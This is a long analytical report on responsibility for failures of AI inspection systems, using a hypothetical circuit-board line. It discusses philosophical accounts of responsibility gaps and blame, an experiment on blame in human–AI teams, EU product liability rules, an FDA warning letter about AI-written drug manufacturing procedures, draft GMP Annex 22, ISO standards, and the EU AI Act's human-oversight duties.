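Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, argues that learning machines can do harm for which it would be unjust to hold anyone responsible. He begins with ordinary machines, whose operators accept responsibility for the results when they follow the manual. If the machine then does something the manual doesn't describe, the manufacturer is responsible. Similarly, people who burn down their own house with a candle are to blame, but if the candle explodes, its manufacturer is. This division is fair because the manual tells the operator what to expect.

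With a learning machine, he thinks, the division breaks down. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A person is responsible for an outcome only if they knew the relevant facts and had enough control to act differently.
2. The maker of a neural network doesn't write its behaviour line by line. Training produces it, and nobody can read it off from the strengths of the connections.
3. If the machine goes on learning in use, its surroundings shape it too, so the maker can't predict what it will do later.
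4. The operator often can't supervise the machine, because it works too fast, has information the operator lacks, or would cost too much to watch.
5. The machine itself can't be responsible.
6. So for some of the harm such machines do, nobody is responsible.

Matthias leaves the fifth step mostly unstated, while *How AI Systems Can Be Blameworthy* lists it as an assumption of the whole debate. One of Matthias's examples is a lift that learns the traffic patterns of a tower block and leaves an executive waiting for half an hour, causing the executive to miss an important meeting. The manufacturer could not have predicted the delay, and nobody was operating the lift. Matthias does not expect society to give up such machines, so he wants morality and the law to address the gap.

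The argument fits the board line only in part. The AI there doesn't learn in use, and the factory can test the supplier's fixed version before installing it, so the third step doesn't apply. The second step is also weaker, because a test shows how often the model errs even if nobody can read its connections. Nobody knew about the effect of the new lamp, but the factory could have found out by repeating the test when the lamp changed.

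The fourth step fits better. Matthias considers whether an expert could check every diagnosis by a machine that looks for lung cancer cells. He answers that if every machine could have its own expert, nobody would need the machine. A manufacturer could argue much the same about the 9,707 boards a day that its operator never sees. But whoever chose that arrangement to save some 13 hours of work a day can be held responsible for it.

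The five cracked test boards that the AI passed under both lamps come closest to a real responsibility gap, because the engineer could not find out why it passed them. Even so, somebody at the factory approved a model that was known to miss 5 defective boards in every 100. Matthias considers this reply and rejects it, arguing that a statistic can't help decide who is responsible because it doesn't guarantee that the machine won't err in a particular case. That seems right about blame but less convincing about answerability, because quality managers answer for error rates all the time. A manager who can't explain why the AI missed one board can still explain why the factory accepted 5 misses in 100, and the customer can dispute those reasons.

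### Too many people, each with a small part

A complicated system can also have the opposite problem, which Helen Nissenbaum called the "problem of many hands". It is one of four barriers to accountability in computing that she listed in 1996, along with software bugs, the habit of blaming the computer, and companies that own software without accepting liability for it, as Elish (2019) recounts in *Moral Crumple Zones*. Her example of many hands is the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave massive overdoses in six known accidents in the 1980s. So many programmers, executives and others had helped to develop it that the responsibility of key individuals was hard to see. Coeckelbergh (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence, Responsibility Attribution, and a Relational Justification of Explainability*, adds a problem of "many things", which on the board line would include the lamp, the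 camera and the tool that bends the boards.

The factory would probably have caught the cracked capacitor if the technician had fitted the old type of lamp. It might also have caught the crack if its change-control list had included lamps, if the supplier had stated what lighting the model needed, or if the operator had been able to report washed-out pictures. Everyone involved can truthfully say that somebody else could have prevented the escape. If each accepts a quarter of the blame, that may be too little to make any of them change what they do.

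This differs from the gap that Matthias describes, because the knowledge existed but nobody had the job of putting it together. The technician knew about the lamp, the engineer knew how the threshold had been set, and the operator could see that the pictures looked wrong.

### Replies to the argument

In *Responding to the (techno) Responsibility Gap(s)*, Friedman sorts those who respond to Matthias into three groups: people who doubt that technology creates responsibility gaps, people who think it does but are not very concerned, and people who are concerned. For a factory, the more useful question is what each response implies it should do after a defect escapes.

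One reply is that an organisation can have duties of its own, which remain even if no employee knew enough to deserve blame. Under ISO 9001, for example, the factory itself had to have evidence that the model was fit for purpose under the new lamp. This reply works well when knowledge is scattered, since collecting it is part of a company's job. It also gives the customer someone to complain to who can usually pay.

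But one of the factory's employees has to photograph the test boards. If the duty belongs only to "the factory", the problem of many hands recurs among its employees, and the next lamp change may go just as badly. To learn from the escape, the factory has to assign the duty to a specific person, for example by requiring the engineer to repeat the detection test whenever a lamp or camera changes. Even a factory that had done all of this might have shipped boards like the five that passed under both lamps.

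In *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*, Tigard (2020) denies that there is a responsibility gap to fill. He disagrees both with pessimists who would cut back or halt the use of AI and with optimists who want to bridge the gap. His follow-up, *Technological Answerability and the Severance Problem*, starts with how people react when someone harms them. A person hurt by a friend's carelessness shows that they are upset, which can lead the friend to apologise and take more care. People also react by demanding reasons from others, which helps to locate responsibility.

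On the board line, the customer would demand an explanation from the quality manager. The manager may never have heard of the lamp, but can find out about it, apologise and have lamps added to change control. The manager's ignorance is a reason to investigate and doesn't excuse them from answering. Coeckelbergh likewise emphasises the people affected by a decision, who may demand reasons for it.

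The approach works only if somebody can get an answer. If the supplier won't describe its training pictures, the manager can apologise for the five boards but can't learn why the AI passed them. The customer may also accept a bad answer, such as "We have retrained the operator", which sounds like a lesson learned even though the operator never saw the boards.

Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven instead set conditions for "meaningful human control" that a system should meet before anything goes wrong. They developed these conditions for autonomous weapons and also apply them to self-driving cars. The system must respond to the human reasons that matter in the situation. Its behaviour must also be traceable to at least one person, involved in its design or use, who is in a position to understand both what the system can do and that others may rightly hold them responsible for its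 effects.

They describe how an army could fail this test if its programmers know a weapon's limits but assume the commanders are responsible for using it, while the commanders accept that responsibility but overestimate the weapon. The board line had a milder version of this problem. The manager who signed every release knew nothing about the lighting in the supplier's training pictures. The supplier presumably knew about it but had no part in signing releases. The factory could give one person both kinds of understanding, perhaps by training the engineer in the model's limits and requiring the engineer's approval before anyone changes a lamp.

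For a factory, this is probably the most useful of the three replies, because an auditor can check whether such a person exists before a customer complains. But it is hard to say how much understanding is enough when nobody can fully explain the model. Even a well-informed engineer could not foresee every error. The engineer also learns only from the errors they hear about. The supplier could improve the model for all its customers, but may never hear about the crack.

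### Why blame tends to reach the operator

Appointing one person to understand the system may also give everyone else somebody to blame. Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame for a system they had little control over. The name comes from the front of a car, which crumples to protect the driver, but here the nearest human operator takes the damage and the technology's reputation is protected.

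One of her cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A relief valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level, so the operators inferred it from a tank that stayed full. They concluded that there was too much water and shut off the backup pumps. Within two weeks, the *Los Angeles Times* attributed the accident mainly to human error in a front-page headline. It later emerged that a clogged pipe involved in the accident had been causing trouble for weeks, and that managers had chosen not to shut down the reactor.

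Another is Air France Flight 447, which crashed in 2009 with 228 people on board. Ice blocked its speed sensors and the autopilot disconnected, leaving the pilots in control. One of them raised the nose until the plane stalled. At the steepest angles, the computer rejected the readings and the stall warning stopped. Each time a pilot correctly lowered the nose, the warning started again. American news coverage focused on the pilots' confusion. A CNN story mentioned only in its second half that Airbus had already begun to replace sensors of that type.

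Elish accepts that the operators and pilots made serious mistakes. In her counterexample, the Therac-25 accidents, press reports blamed the computer and the lawsuits targeted the manufacturer. Those accidents came to public attention slowly, after months of inquiry, and she expects moral crumple zones to form mainly in the immediate aftermath of a highly publicised accident. She writes about public perception, particularly in the United States, not legal liability. She chose well-known accidents to illustrate an idea, so they can't show how often moral crumple zones form.

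The board line's records would make it easy to blame the operator, whose name is logged next to each of the 293 boards the AI flags each day. If the operator cleared a cracked board because camera 2's picture was washed out, and the board later fails, the log will contain an override with a name, a time and a reason. Unless the log also records the lamp's condition, the failure will look like operator error.

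### Experiments on blame in human–AI teams

Experiments published in April 2026 suggest that people hold a worker more responsible for a team's mistake when the worker's teammate is an AI rather than a human. *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams* (Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) reports four online experiments with a total of 1,801 English-speaking participants. Each participant read about a worker who processed bank loans with either an AI or a human colleague. An audit then found that the team had made a mistake, but participants did not learn which member had made it.

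Participants used a slider to set the worker's share of the responsibility, from 0 (none) to 100 (all). Some imagined themselves as the worker, and others judged somebody else. The effect size in the last column, Cohen's d, is the difference between the two averages divided by the standard deviation.

| Mistake and worker judged | Participants | Worker paired with AI | Worker paired with colleague | Effect size |
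|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1. Discrimination; oneself | 302 | 47.8 | 40.8 | 0.24 |
| 2. Falsified financial details; another person | 602, with next row | 64.6 | 51.4 | 0.71 |
| 2. Wrong file numbers; another person | – | 65.0 | 53.8 | 0.60 |
| 3. Loans too large to repay; oneself | 296 | 58.9 | 48.5 | 0.52 |
| 4. Discrimination; another person | 601, with next row | 64.1 | 55.1 | 0.40 |
| 4. Discrimination; oneself | – | 55.6 | 45.3 | 0.46 |

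The worker's share of the responsibility was 7 to 13 points higher with an AI teammate than with a colleague in every comparison, even when participants were judging themselves. In the second experiment, the seriousness of the mistake made no significant difference. Participants still gave the AI between about 35 and 52 points out of 100. They also disagreed more when the teammate was an AI. For the falsified details, the standard deviation was about 23 points with an AI teammate and 11 with a colleague.

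Nyilasy and colleagues think the worker gets more of the blame because people see an AI as less free to choose its actions. Participants in the second experiment rated the worker as much more autonomous when the teammate was an AI. Statistically, this difference accounted for 5.3 of the 12.2 points by which responsibility shifted on average. The explanation is tentative because the researchers measured these views but did not vary them. They found no sign that the shift came from a threat to participants' self-worth or from a belief that an AI has less of a mind.

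Nyilasy and colleagues treat an even split as the correct answer because the text gave no reason to blame either member, but anybody who believes that only people can be morally responsible should move the slider to 100. By that standard, the participants blamed the worker too little. The experiments are also limited because the researchers did not register their predictions in advance, every scenario involved a bank, and participants judged an imagined mistake. The slider had no position for a supplier or a manager, so the results don't show whether people would rather have blamed one of them.

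The results are consistent with Elish's cases, and Nyilasy and colleagues warn that such blame can distort what organisations learn when the real fault lies in the model or the wider system. On the board line, an operator who expects to be blamed for every crack they cleared has a good reason not to mention the washed-out pictures, and the investigator would lose a useful clue. The researchers recommend safe channels for reporting near misses and clear rules on who may override the AI. A factory could also finish the investigation before deciding whether anyone deserves blame.

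### Who pays under the EU's new rules

Compensation is easier to settle than blame, because under product liability law the injured person doesn't have to show that anybody was careless. The EU's revised rules are in its *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), which member states must write into national law by 9 December 2026. The directive covers products placed on the market from that date. Many descriptions, including the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products*, give the start as "after 9 December 2026", but a correction of 7 May 2026 changed the official text to "after 8 December 2026". Earlier products stay under the 1985 directive, however late they fail.

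Only individuals can claim, and not for damage to property used exclusively for professional purposes. The customer whose machine failed must therefore rely on its contract with the factory or on other national law. If the board had instead gone into a domestic heater and the cracked capacitor had started a fire in somebody's home, the householder could claim from both the heater's manufacturer and the board factory, which made the defective component. Each can be liable for the whole amount, and neither can reduce it by showing that a third party also contributed. The householder doesn't have to work out how responsibility is divided among the companies, which can argue over that afterwards.

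The householder must prove that the product was defective, that they suffered damage, and that the defect caused it. Because the companies hold most of the evidence, the directive requires the court to order the defendant to disclose the relevant evidence it has once the householder has presented enough to make the claim plausible. The court must limit disclosure to what is necessary and proportionate. It can also protect trade secrets and require the defendant to present the evidence in a form that is easy to understand. If the defendant fails to disclose, the court presumes that the product was defective.

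Some cases remain too difficult even after disclosure. The court must then presume the defect, the causal link or both, if two conditions hold:

- The claimant faces excessive difficulties in proving the point, in particular because of technical or scientific complexity.
- The claimant shows that the point is likely.

The defendant can rebut any of these presumptions, so complexity alone is not enough for a claimant to win. The directive's articles don't define "excessive" or "likely", and much will depend on how courts interpret those words.

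In the heater case, the householder may not need the presumption for complex cases, because a cracked capacitor is a defect whether or not anyone can explain why the AI missed it. The presumption would matter more in a claim against the AI's supplier. Software now counts as a product, and if a product's purpose is to prevent damage, courts must take into account any failure to prevent it. An inspection model might qualify as such a product. The supplier could reply that the model's purpose is to sort boards, and that the factory knew it would miss some defects.

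The directive also addresses some of Matthias's concerns. When judging whether a product is defective, courts must consider the effect of any ability it has to keep learning after sale. A manufacturer can usually escape liability by proving that the defect probably arose after the product was sold, but not if the defect comes from software that the manufacturer still controls, for instance because it can send updates. If the lift in his example had injured the executive, its maker might not be able to escape liability by showing that the lift had learned the fault after sale. Missing the meeting would not by itself count as damage.

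A manufacturer can escape liability by proving that the scientific and technical knowledge of the time did not allow anyone to discover the defect, although member states may restrict this defence. Its own ignorance is not enough. An inspector found the crack in the stored picture, so the factory could hardly argue that nobody could have discovered it.

The right to compensation usually ends ten years after the product was placed on the market, or 25 years if an injury is slow to appear. At 10,000 boards a day, the factory would have to store about 25 million pictures to cover ten years. It could delete them sooner, but it might then have little evidence to rebut a presumption. The directive refers to evidence at the defendant's disposal, so it is less clear what happens if the factory never kept a log.

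The factory would not learn anything about lamps just by paying the householder. The rules may even discourage frank CAPA reports, since a claimant can ask the court to order their disclosure. But if the factory leaves the lamp out of its report to avoid this, the next technician to replace a lamp will have no warning.

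## What do regulators and quality standards require of human review?

Inspectors can enforce quality rules before a product has hurt anyone and even if no customer has complained, whereas liability law takes effect after an injury. The good manufacturing practice (GMP) rules for medicines are among the strictest. In 2026 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) used them against a company that had let AI agents write its procedures.

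### The warning letter to Purolea

FDA's *Warning Letter 320-26-58* (2026), dated 2 April, lists what investigators found at Purolea Cosmetics Lab, a maker of homeopathic medicines in Livonia, Michigan. The company told them it used AI agents to help comply with FDA rules. The agents had written its product specifications, procedures and master production records, which set out how to make each batch. Some details about the agents are redacted in the public copy.

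The investigators also found that Purolea had sold medicines without process validation, meaning it had not gathered evidence that its manufacturing process reliably yields a product that meets its specifications. The owner replied that she had not known the law required this, because the AI agent had never told her.

FDA cited Purolea under 21 CFR 211.22(c), a rule decades older than AI agents. It makes the quality unit responsible for approving or rejecting every procedure and specification that affects a medicine's identity, strength, quality or purity. FDA did not object to drafting documents with AI, but a company that does so must check that they are accurate and comply with GMP, which Purolea had not done. If Purolea resumes production, an authorised person from its quality unit must review and clear any AI output or recommendation the company uses for GMP work.

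Investigators also saw insects, filth and leaves in Purolea's building, and a loading-bay door that opened the manufacturing area directly to the outside. Purolea had released products without testing them for microbes and had not properly tested its ingredients, including some at risk of a contamination that has killed people elsewhere. Nobody had made sure that batch records were reviewed before release. Two of the products, for shingles and genital herpes, were unapproved drugs.

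Quality Digest argues that everything in the letter about AI follows from these basic failures. This is largely convincing, since a quality unit that neglects batch records is unlikely to study an AI's procedures. The case therefore gives little guidance on how FDA would judge AI review at a well-run plant. An attorney quoted in *FDA warns firm for inappropriate use of AI in drug manufacturing* (Eglovitch, 2026) said the letter does not mean the agency opposes AI.

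The missing validation is more instructive because a careful reader could check every line of an AI-written procedure and never notice that the company lacks a different procedure. To notice the gap, the reader has to already know the rules or work from a list of requirements that did not come from the AI.

FDA did not specify how thorough a review has to be. If an AI drafts a procedure for counting printed labels, a specialist who reads it for two minutes would leave the same signature as one who traces every limit to the approved specification and tries the procedure on the packaging line. European regulators haven't settled the question either. For a workshop in the summer of 2026, the European Medicines Agency (EMA) asked experts what level and form of human oversight AI still needs once other safeguards are in place. It also asked whether that oversight would be enough to ensure accuracy,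 traceability and accountability, according to its page about the workshop, *Good manufacturing practice*.

### Less testing of the model, more monitoring of the person

Europe's planned rules on AI in medicines manufacture go into much more detail. As the European Commission's *Stakeholders' Consultation on EudraLex Volume 4* explains, EMA's inspectors wrote a new annex to the EU's GMP guide with PIC/S, the association of inspectorates. The draft, called Annex 22, covers AI models in "critical" uses, meaning those with a direct impact on patient safety, product quality or data integrity. It also matters outside Europe, because manufacturers that export to the EU have to meet EU GMP.

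Under the PIC/S draft, a company first describes what the model is for and what inputs it will receive, including rare ones. An expert in the process approves that description and the pass mark before testing begins. The test data must be new to the model, and people who have seen them should not help train it. If a company is too small to separate these roles, someone who has seen the test data may work on training only alongside a colleague who hasn't.

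Under Section 3.3, a company may test a model less if the model advises a person who makes the decision. The company must then describe that person's responsibility and monitor their training and "consistent performance" as it would for any other manual process. Under Section 10.5, the company should also keep records of the review. For critical processes or lightly tested models, this may mean that someone reviews or tests every output.

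A rough calculation shows how much testing a reviewer can replace. Suppose a plant tries a label-checking model on only 60 faulty labels, and the model catches them all. By Tan's rule of thumb, the model might still miss up to 3 ÷ 60 = 5% of faulty labels. If a person reviews every label and finds 84% of the faults that the model misses, far fewer get through:

*upper limit on missed faults ≈ 5% × (1 − 0.84) = 0.8%*

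The plant would need to test the model alone on about 375 faulty labels, without a miss, to show the same. With the reviewer, it needs about 315 fewer. If the reviewer finds only 66%, as people following the robot did, 1.7% of faults could get through, and the reduction falls to about 115 labels.

The plant can't assume either rate. It has to measure how well the reviewer finds the faults the model misses, but its short test turned up none of those faults. A company that tests its model less also knows less about what the reviewer has to catch. The exchange therefore seems reasonable when a reviewer can easily see a mistake in each output, such as a wrong date on a label. It would not have helped the packaging site, where each deviation rating looked plausible on its own.

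ISPE (2025), an industry association of pharmaceutical engineers, objected to the review clause for a different reason. It called section 10.5 too prescriptive and warned that it could discourage the use of machine learning. It would rather have software watch for anomalies and send only those to an expert. Such software might well have flagged a site without a single high-risk deviation, but it would be less likely to flag one high-confidence error that resembles the correct outputs around it.

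### The other clauses, applied to circuit boards

Annex 22 will not apply to electronics, but the board line's figures show how the clauses would work.

Section 4.3 requires the model's pass mark to be at least as high as the performance of the process it replaces. Suppose inspectors found 92 of every 100 defective boards before the factory bought its AI model, and the model finds 95. If the operator then wrongly clears 5 of those 95, the line catches only 90, fewer than before, even though the model meets the requirement. It would be better to compare the old process with the whole new one, including the operator.

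Many companies could not make either comparison. In *Europe Tried to Ban Generative AI From Critical GMP*, Drapeau (2026) says most organisations have never measured the error rate of the human process they want to automate. ISPE objects that a direct comparison may sometimes be impossible, because introducing AI can change the process. That may be true of a redesigned production step, but for a visual inspection, a set of products with known faults would usually be enough to compare the two.

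The draft also requires companies to divide the inputs into subgroups where relevant, for example by site or type of defect, and to test enough items in each. If a test included only ten thin-solder boards and the AI found five, its true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 20% to 80%. A company that reported only the overall 95% would not comply.

Under section 8, the system should record which features of the test data led to each model decision, using methods such as SHAP, LIME or heatmaps. Someone then reviews these features before the company approves the test results. A reviewer might find that the model reacts to a shadow beside the joint. But the section applies during testing, so it would not give an investigator an explanation for a board that fails a year later. The review also depends on the heatmap being accurate, which is often uncertain.

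Under Section 9 of the draft, the system should log the model's confidence in each test result, and the company should consider an "undecided" outcome when confidence is very low. The draft does not call for a check that stated confidence matches actual error rates. Without that check, the boards marked undecided may not be the ones the model is most likely to misjudge.

Section 10 would have helped most with the cracked capacitor. It puts the model, the system around it and the whole process under change control. After any change, including one to the physical objects the model examines, the company must consider retesting the model and justify any decision not to. Companies should also monitor the model's performance and any drift in its inputs. The draft gives a change in lighting as an example, so a factory that followed it would have had a reason to retest the model when the technician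 fitted a brighter lamp.

### The proposed exclusion of generative AI

The draft covers only models that stay fixed during use and always give the same output for the same input. It says companies should not use models that keep learning or give varying outputs, or generative AI (including large language models), in critical applications. They may use generative AI in non-critical work if qualified people take responsibility for checking that its outputs are suitable.

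Varying output is a fairly weak reason for an exclusion. As Drapeau says, medicines makers already manage biological tests that vary, and people who vary even more. A fixed model can also be wrong in exactly the same way every time. He gives better reasons why language models fit the draft badly:

- A company can't prove that its test cases were absent from training data it has never seen.
- A model's account of its reasoning is only more output.
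- The probability a model assigns to a piece of text does not measure whether the text is true.
- A supplier can change a hosted model without the customer noticing.

A company could overcome some of these difficulties. It could write new deviation reports after the model's training has ended, so that the model cannot have seen the test cases. It could also run a downloadable model on its own computers, where no supplier can update it. The problems that make a reviewer's job hard, those with confidence and explanations, would remain.

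The exclusion depends on the term "direct impact", which the draft does not define, as ISPE complains. The medicines plant that uses agents to handle its deviations might argue that their impact is only indirect, because a specialist approves everything. An inspector might reply that a deviation wrongly rated minor can let a bad batch reach patients. If the plant's argument succeeded, a quick approval would be enough to take a language model out of the critical class. Drapeau adds that the draft never uses the word "agent".

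The final text may drop the draft's exclusion of language models from critical uses. EMA (2026) reported in February that the draft had drawn about 1,300 comments, and industry groups asked for a more flexible approach that could allow these uses. Brendan Cuddy, who chairs EMA's inspectors' working group, said in an interview with O'Connell (2026), *What Reliance, Annex 1, And AI Mean For The Future Of GMP*, that the drafting group would decide whether the text could shift its focus from the type of model to the model's impact on product quality and patient safety, and how to reduce the risks.

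At the workshop on 30 June, experts presented evidence on safeguards, which the drafting group reviewed in private the next day. EMA had also asked the experts whether any critical decisions would remain unsafe under every combination of safeguards and oversight. The working group planned to give the European Commission a final text in the last quarter of 2026, according to EMA's *The 3-year work plan for the Inspectors Working Group* (2026). Pharmaceutical Online reported that Annex 22 was still a consultation draft as of 4 November. The annex, including the published exclusion, was therefore not in force.

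By contrast, the FDA's draft guidance of January 2025 sets out seven steps for judging whether a model is credible enough for one defined use, according to Drapeau. It doesn't sort models by whether their output varies.

### ISO 9001 does not mandate AI

Outside the pharmaceutical industry, many factories follow ISO 9001, and some claims about its new edition have been mistaken. The August 2025 draft had no new mandatory requirements on AI or digitalisation, according to NEPIC's *The new Draft International Standard (DIS) for ISO 9001:2026 has officially landed*. In December 2024, Diesing had written in *Sustainability and Technology are Shaping the Next ISO 9001 Update* that coming revisions would align the standard with technologies including AI.

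The final version of the new ISO 9001 almost certainly does not require factories to adopt AI. ISO's summary of the changes highlights clearer wording, quality culture and leadership, and the separation of risks from opportunities, but does not list AI. The new edition also has a longer annex of guidance, which LRQA says adds no obligations.

ISO 9001 still applies to AI through its general requirements. The 2015 edition, the core of which ISO has kept, requires an organisation to decide what competence its people need, evaluate whether any training worked, and keep evidence. Where applicable, the organisation must also act to prevent human error. An auditor could therefore ask how the factory knows that the board line's operator can recognise thin solder. The factory might produce a training certificate or the operator's results on boards with known faults. ISO 9001 does not specify which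 evidence to use, although only the results show whether the operator finds the defects.

Much depends on the auditor. NSF, a certification company, says in *ISO 9001:2026 published on September 16, 2026* that audits will continue to focus on effectiveness over paperwork. It expects auditors to pay more attention to data integrity and the management of change.

ISO has a separate standard for managing AI, ISO/IEC 42001, which it published with the International Electrotechnical Commission in December 2023. It too is voluntary, and a factory can hold an ISO 9001 certificate without it. An organisation that adopts it must assess the risks of its AI systems and their possible effects on people and society. It must also compare its safeguards with a list in the standard and justify any omissions. The list covers matters such as responsibilities, testing, monitoring, event logs and suppliers.

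The guidance in ISO/IEC 42001 includes having people review an AI's outputs and giving them the authority to override it. The standard does not set a detection rate for these reviewers or prescribe a test of their work. A certificate shows that the organisation has a system for managing AI, but a customer who wants to know how many cracked capacitors reach the warehouse would need to ask for the inspection results.

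### The EU AI Act and the factory floor

The EU's AI Act is binding, but its main duties apply only to AI systems it classes as "high-risk". It assigns some of these duties to the provider, usually the company that developed the system, and others to the deployer, the organisation that uses it. On the board line, the supplier would be the provider and the factory would be the deployer. Four of the Act's articles concern human review.

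Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires a high-risk system to record events automatically, so that people can trace how it worked and identify risks. Article 14 requires the provider to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively. They must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it. They must also be able to remain aware that they may rely on the system too much, which the article calls automation bias.

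Under Article 17, the provider must have a quality management system that covers testing, data, incident reports and monitoring after sale. Under Article 26, the deployer must follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system, and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The deployer must also keep the logs under its control for at least six months. Six months would be too short for many product complaints, and a manufacturer can usually face a claim over a defective product for ten years.

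The Act specifies an amount of review in one case, when a system identifies a person remotely from biometric data such as their face. At least two competent people must separately confirm the match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for police and border authorities. The rule sets a minimum number of reviewers but includes no measure of how often they are right.

Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 postponed the high-risk duties for standalone systems in listed areas from August 2026 to December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products to August 2028, according to *Mandatory requirements for high-risk AI systems in EU postponed* (2026), an article by the news agency Report. The article quotes legal consultant Andres Ojaver, who blames the delay on unready infrastructure and slow work on common technical standards. Those standards could eventually specify what effective oversight means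 in practice.

Many factory inspection systems will stay outside the high-risk class even then. According to Mondaq's *Stakeholder input will influence guidelines for AI Act implementation in healthcare*, a system can fall into that class if it serves one of the areas in a separate list. It can also do so as a safety component of a product covered by certain EU laws, such as those on medical devices, but only if the product needs an assessment by an outside body.

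The board line's AI fits neither description, because it stays in the factory to sort boards and does not become part of what the customer buys. This holds even if some of the boards go into medical devices, although the device makers may demand evidence about the inspection under their own rules. A model that inspects tablets would probably be outside the class too, because the Act's list of laws for safety components does not include those on medicines, but it would be within the scope of Annex 22.

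The factory could still end up with a high-risk system if it uses AI to monitor its reviewers. The Act's high-risk list includes AI that evaluates workers' performance and behaviour, so an AI tool that rates how attentively each operator checks the flagged boards could be covered, even though the inspection model is not. Counting the planted defects each operator finds involves no AI and should not raise this problem.

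### Which requirements test the review?

A useful way to compare the rules is by whether they would expose a careless reviewer, such as the board line's operator who overrides flags at random but whose log looks the same as a perfect operator's.

| Requirement | What it requires | Would it expose the random operator? |
|---|---|---|
| US rule 211.22(c) | The quality unit approves or rejects procedures and specifications | No, it requires an approval |
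| Draft Annex 22, section 3.3 | Monitoring of the reviewer's training and consistent performance | Yes, if the company uses items whose condition it knows |
| Draft Annex 22, section 4.3 | A model at least as good as the process it replaces | No, it tests the model |
| Draft Annex 22, section 10.5 | Records of the review, and perhaps a review or test of every output | The records would not; independent tests of the outputs would |
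| ISO 9001 | Evidence of competence; records of release | Only if the evidence includes test results |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Safeguards chosen after a risk assessment | Only if the organisation chooses such a test |
| AI Act, Article 12 | Automatic logs | No |
| AI Act, Article 14 | A design that allows effective oversight | Not in daily use; a trial with users might reveal a bad design |
| AI Act, Article 17 | The provider's quality management system | No, unless the provider also studies its customers' reviewers |
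| AI Act, Article 26 | Competent, trained overseers with authority; monitoring; logs | Not necessarily, as it sets no test of their work |

Some of the requirements that would not detect the random operator are still valuable. Nobody could investigate a failure without logs, and an operator who spots a bad board can't stop it without authority. But a company can meet these requirements without knowing how many errors its reviewers catch.

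Section 3.3 of Annex 22 comes closest to requiring a test of the reviewer, but it has two gaps. It applies only when the company has reduced its testing of the model, although reviewers also make mistakes with the output of well-tested models. Its standard of consistency is also inadequate, because an operator can consistently miss every thin joint.

The phrase "like any other manual process" may fill part of the gap. The EU GMP guide's annex on sterile medicines, which is in force, already sets a demanding standard for one manual process. People who inspect filled containers by eye must requalify at least once a year on samples with known defects, and the test must account for bad conditions such as a fast line or fatigue. If regulatory inspectors apply the same standard to people who check an AI, companies will have to measure how well those people detect errors.

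For documents, Drapeau suggests that a reviewer should show that, under realistic time pressure, they can spot an invented reference, an unsupported claim about what caused a deviation, or an altered fact. The result would hold only for that person, AI system, version and task, and a change to any of them would call for a reassessment.

This is a much better test than a certificate in "AI awareness", but it could take a lot of time. If five specialists each use two AI tools, and each tool has an important update every quarter, the plant would need 5 × 2 × 4 = 40 reassessments a year. With 30 test documents at ten minutes each, they would take 200 hours. Even then, a specialist who found 25 errors in 30 faulty documents might have a true detection rate anywhere from about 65% to 94%. The plant could save time by running the full test once a year and, after an update, retesting only the kinds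 of error that the update has made more common or harder to see. It would first have to test the new version of the model to identify them.
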